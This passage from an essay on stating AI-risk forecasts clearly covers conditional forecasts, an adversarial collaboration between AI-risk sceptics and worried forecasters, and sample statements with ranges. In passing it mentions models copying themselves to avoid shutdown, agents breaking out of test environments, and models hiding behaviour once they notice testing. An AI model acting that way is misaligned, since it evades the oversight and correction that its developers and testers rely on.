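A conditional forecast states such assumptions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, two safeguards together would bring the risk back close to 0.3%. Removing the whole increase of 1.2 percentage points would save at least 1,200 lives a year on average. A government can compare that figure with the cost of the safeguards, which it couldn't do if it were told only that language models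 make epidemics more likely.

But conditional forecasts can mislead people about causes. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. A forecaster may correctly say that the economy will probably be bad if that party wins, even if the party does nothing to harm the economy.

A forecast about slowing AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose there is an equal chance that AI proves fairly safe or very dangerous. A slowdown would halve the risk either way, from 4% to 2% in the safe case and from 40% to 20% in the dangerous one. But governments are much more likely to slow AI down if it looks dangerous, say 80% of the time compared with 10%. The chance of catastrophe is then

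- if governments slow AI down: (0.05 × 2% + 0.40 × 20%) / 0.45 = 18%
- if they don't: (0.45 × 4% + 0.10 × 40%) / 0.55 = about 10.5%

Most slowdowns happen in the case where AI is dangerous, so comparing these forecasts mixes the effect of a slowdown with the reason for it. An opponent of regulation could therefore quote the forecasts, which are correct, as proof that slowing down makes things worse. A speaker can avoid this by saying, "Whatever AI turns out to be like, I think a slowdown would halve the risk." This may be the most useful thing she can say if she has no settled figure for the risk itself.

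### Eight weeks with the other side

People might also improve their views by arguing with opponents who know the subject. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute arranged this for 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours and the typical worried participant spent 31. The institute published the study in 2024 and summarises it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

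The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both medians changed by about a fifth, but the worried group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants also said the arguments weren't what had moved them.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from the extinction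 of animals when humans arrived.

The sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40% when asked about a wider set of disasters, including a large fall in population or well-being, over the next thousand years. The sceptics would seem extremely optimistic to someone who heard only their 0.12% figure, and pessimistic to someone who heard only the 30%.

The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring them closer together. One of the best was expected to close only about 1.2 points of their 22.7-point gap. Among the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of danger would change their views. The figures date from 2023, before AI agents started breaking out of test environments, so asking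 the same 22 people again would show whether they revised their views as promised. Most of the questions won't have answers until 2030.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the 2022 tournament ended the same way, although it rewarded people for sharing good arguments. Scientists who run joint studies with their rivals do somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their rival's did. This may be easier when rivals can run an experiment, which the AI forecasters couldn't do. Debate is still worthwhile, because it showed that the two groups of forecasters disagreed mainly about speed and about how far to trust theory,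 which their estimates of 0.12% and 20% didn't show.

Forecasting Research Institute also disclosed that its funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement had helped to choose the worried participants. Readers need to know this because those participants may not be typical of worried experts. One reader argued that the two sides also had unequal stakes, because members of the worried group are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That seems broadly right, though a superforecaster known for distrusting dramatic predictions has some pride at stake. AIRO has a similar problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all four of its first models. The lowest and highest forecasts for 2050 came from different companies, but readers should still know who built the models.

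### Two statements rewritten

"I'm broadly optimistic about AI" gives a listener almost nothing to use or check. Without stating a probability, the speaker could say:

> "I think people will very probably still control their future in 2040, as long as independent inspectors can test new models and block a release. The danger is big enough that I'd pay for those inspectors, but I wouldn't halt development. My main reason is that dangerous behaviour has mostly shown up in tests, before models could do lasting harm. I could easily change my mind, and I would if a model hid such behaviour from its testers. I work for an AI company and own shares in it."

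A pessimist could say:

> "I think there is a grave danger that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2040 if companies keep racing to have AI build its own successors. I don't think this is the most likely outcome, but I'd stop the largest training runs today, even if we had to give up a lot to do it. My main reason is that nobody can tell whether a capable model has the aims its makers intended or is behaving well because it has noticed it is being tested. I would change my mind if someone found a reliable way to expose hidden aims, but not just because a year passed without incident. I work for a safety charity, and most of my friends agree with me."

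Because listeners misread phrases such as "very probably" and "grave danger", both speakers also say which measures they would and wouldn't support. This shows roughly where they stand on those measures but helps little with others. Suppose the optimist adds that she puts the risk at 2% to 8%, and the pessimist says 25% to 45%. With the costs used earlier, the safeguard is worth adopting if the risk is above 1%, and the halt if it is above 20%. Both speakers should therefore support the safeguard and only the pessimist should support the halt, which matches what they said. A listener can also work out that the optimist would be undecided about a measure she never mentioned, such as one worth adopting only if the risk is above 5%.

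People who give a range should say what its ends mean. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6. The three unseen sides might all have stars, so it could be as high as 4/6. Going by the sides you have seen, you might answer 1/3. The optimist's 8% could likewise be the highest chance she can't rule out or the highest she finds likely, and a cautious regulator would want to know which.

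The two ranges differ by at least a factor of three, but the speakers assume different conditions. The optimist assumes that inspectors can block a release, and the pessimist assumes that companies keep racing. If the optimist would say 20% to 40% if companies keep racing, the two speakers may agree about the danger and differ only about which future to expect. To find out, each needs to give a range under the other's condition.
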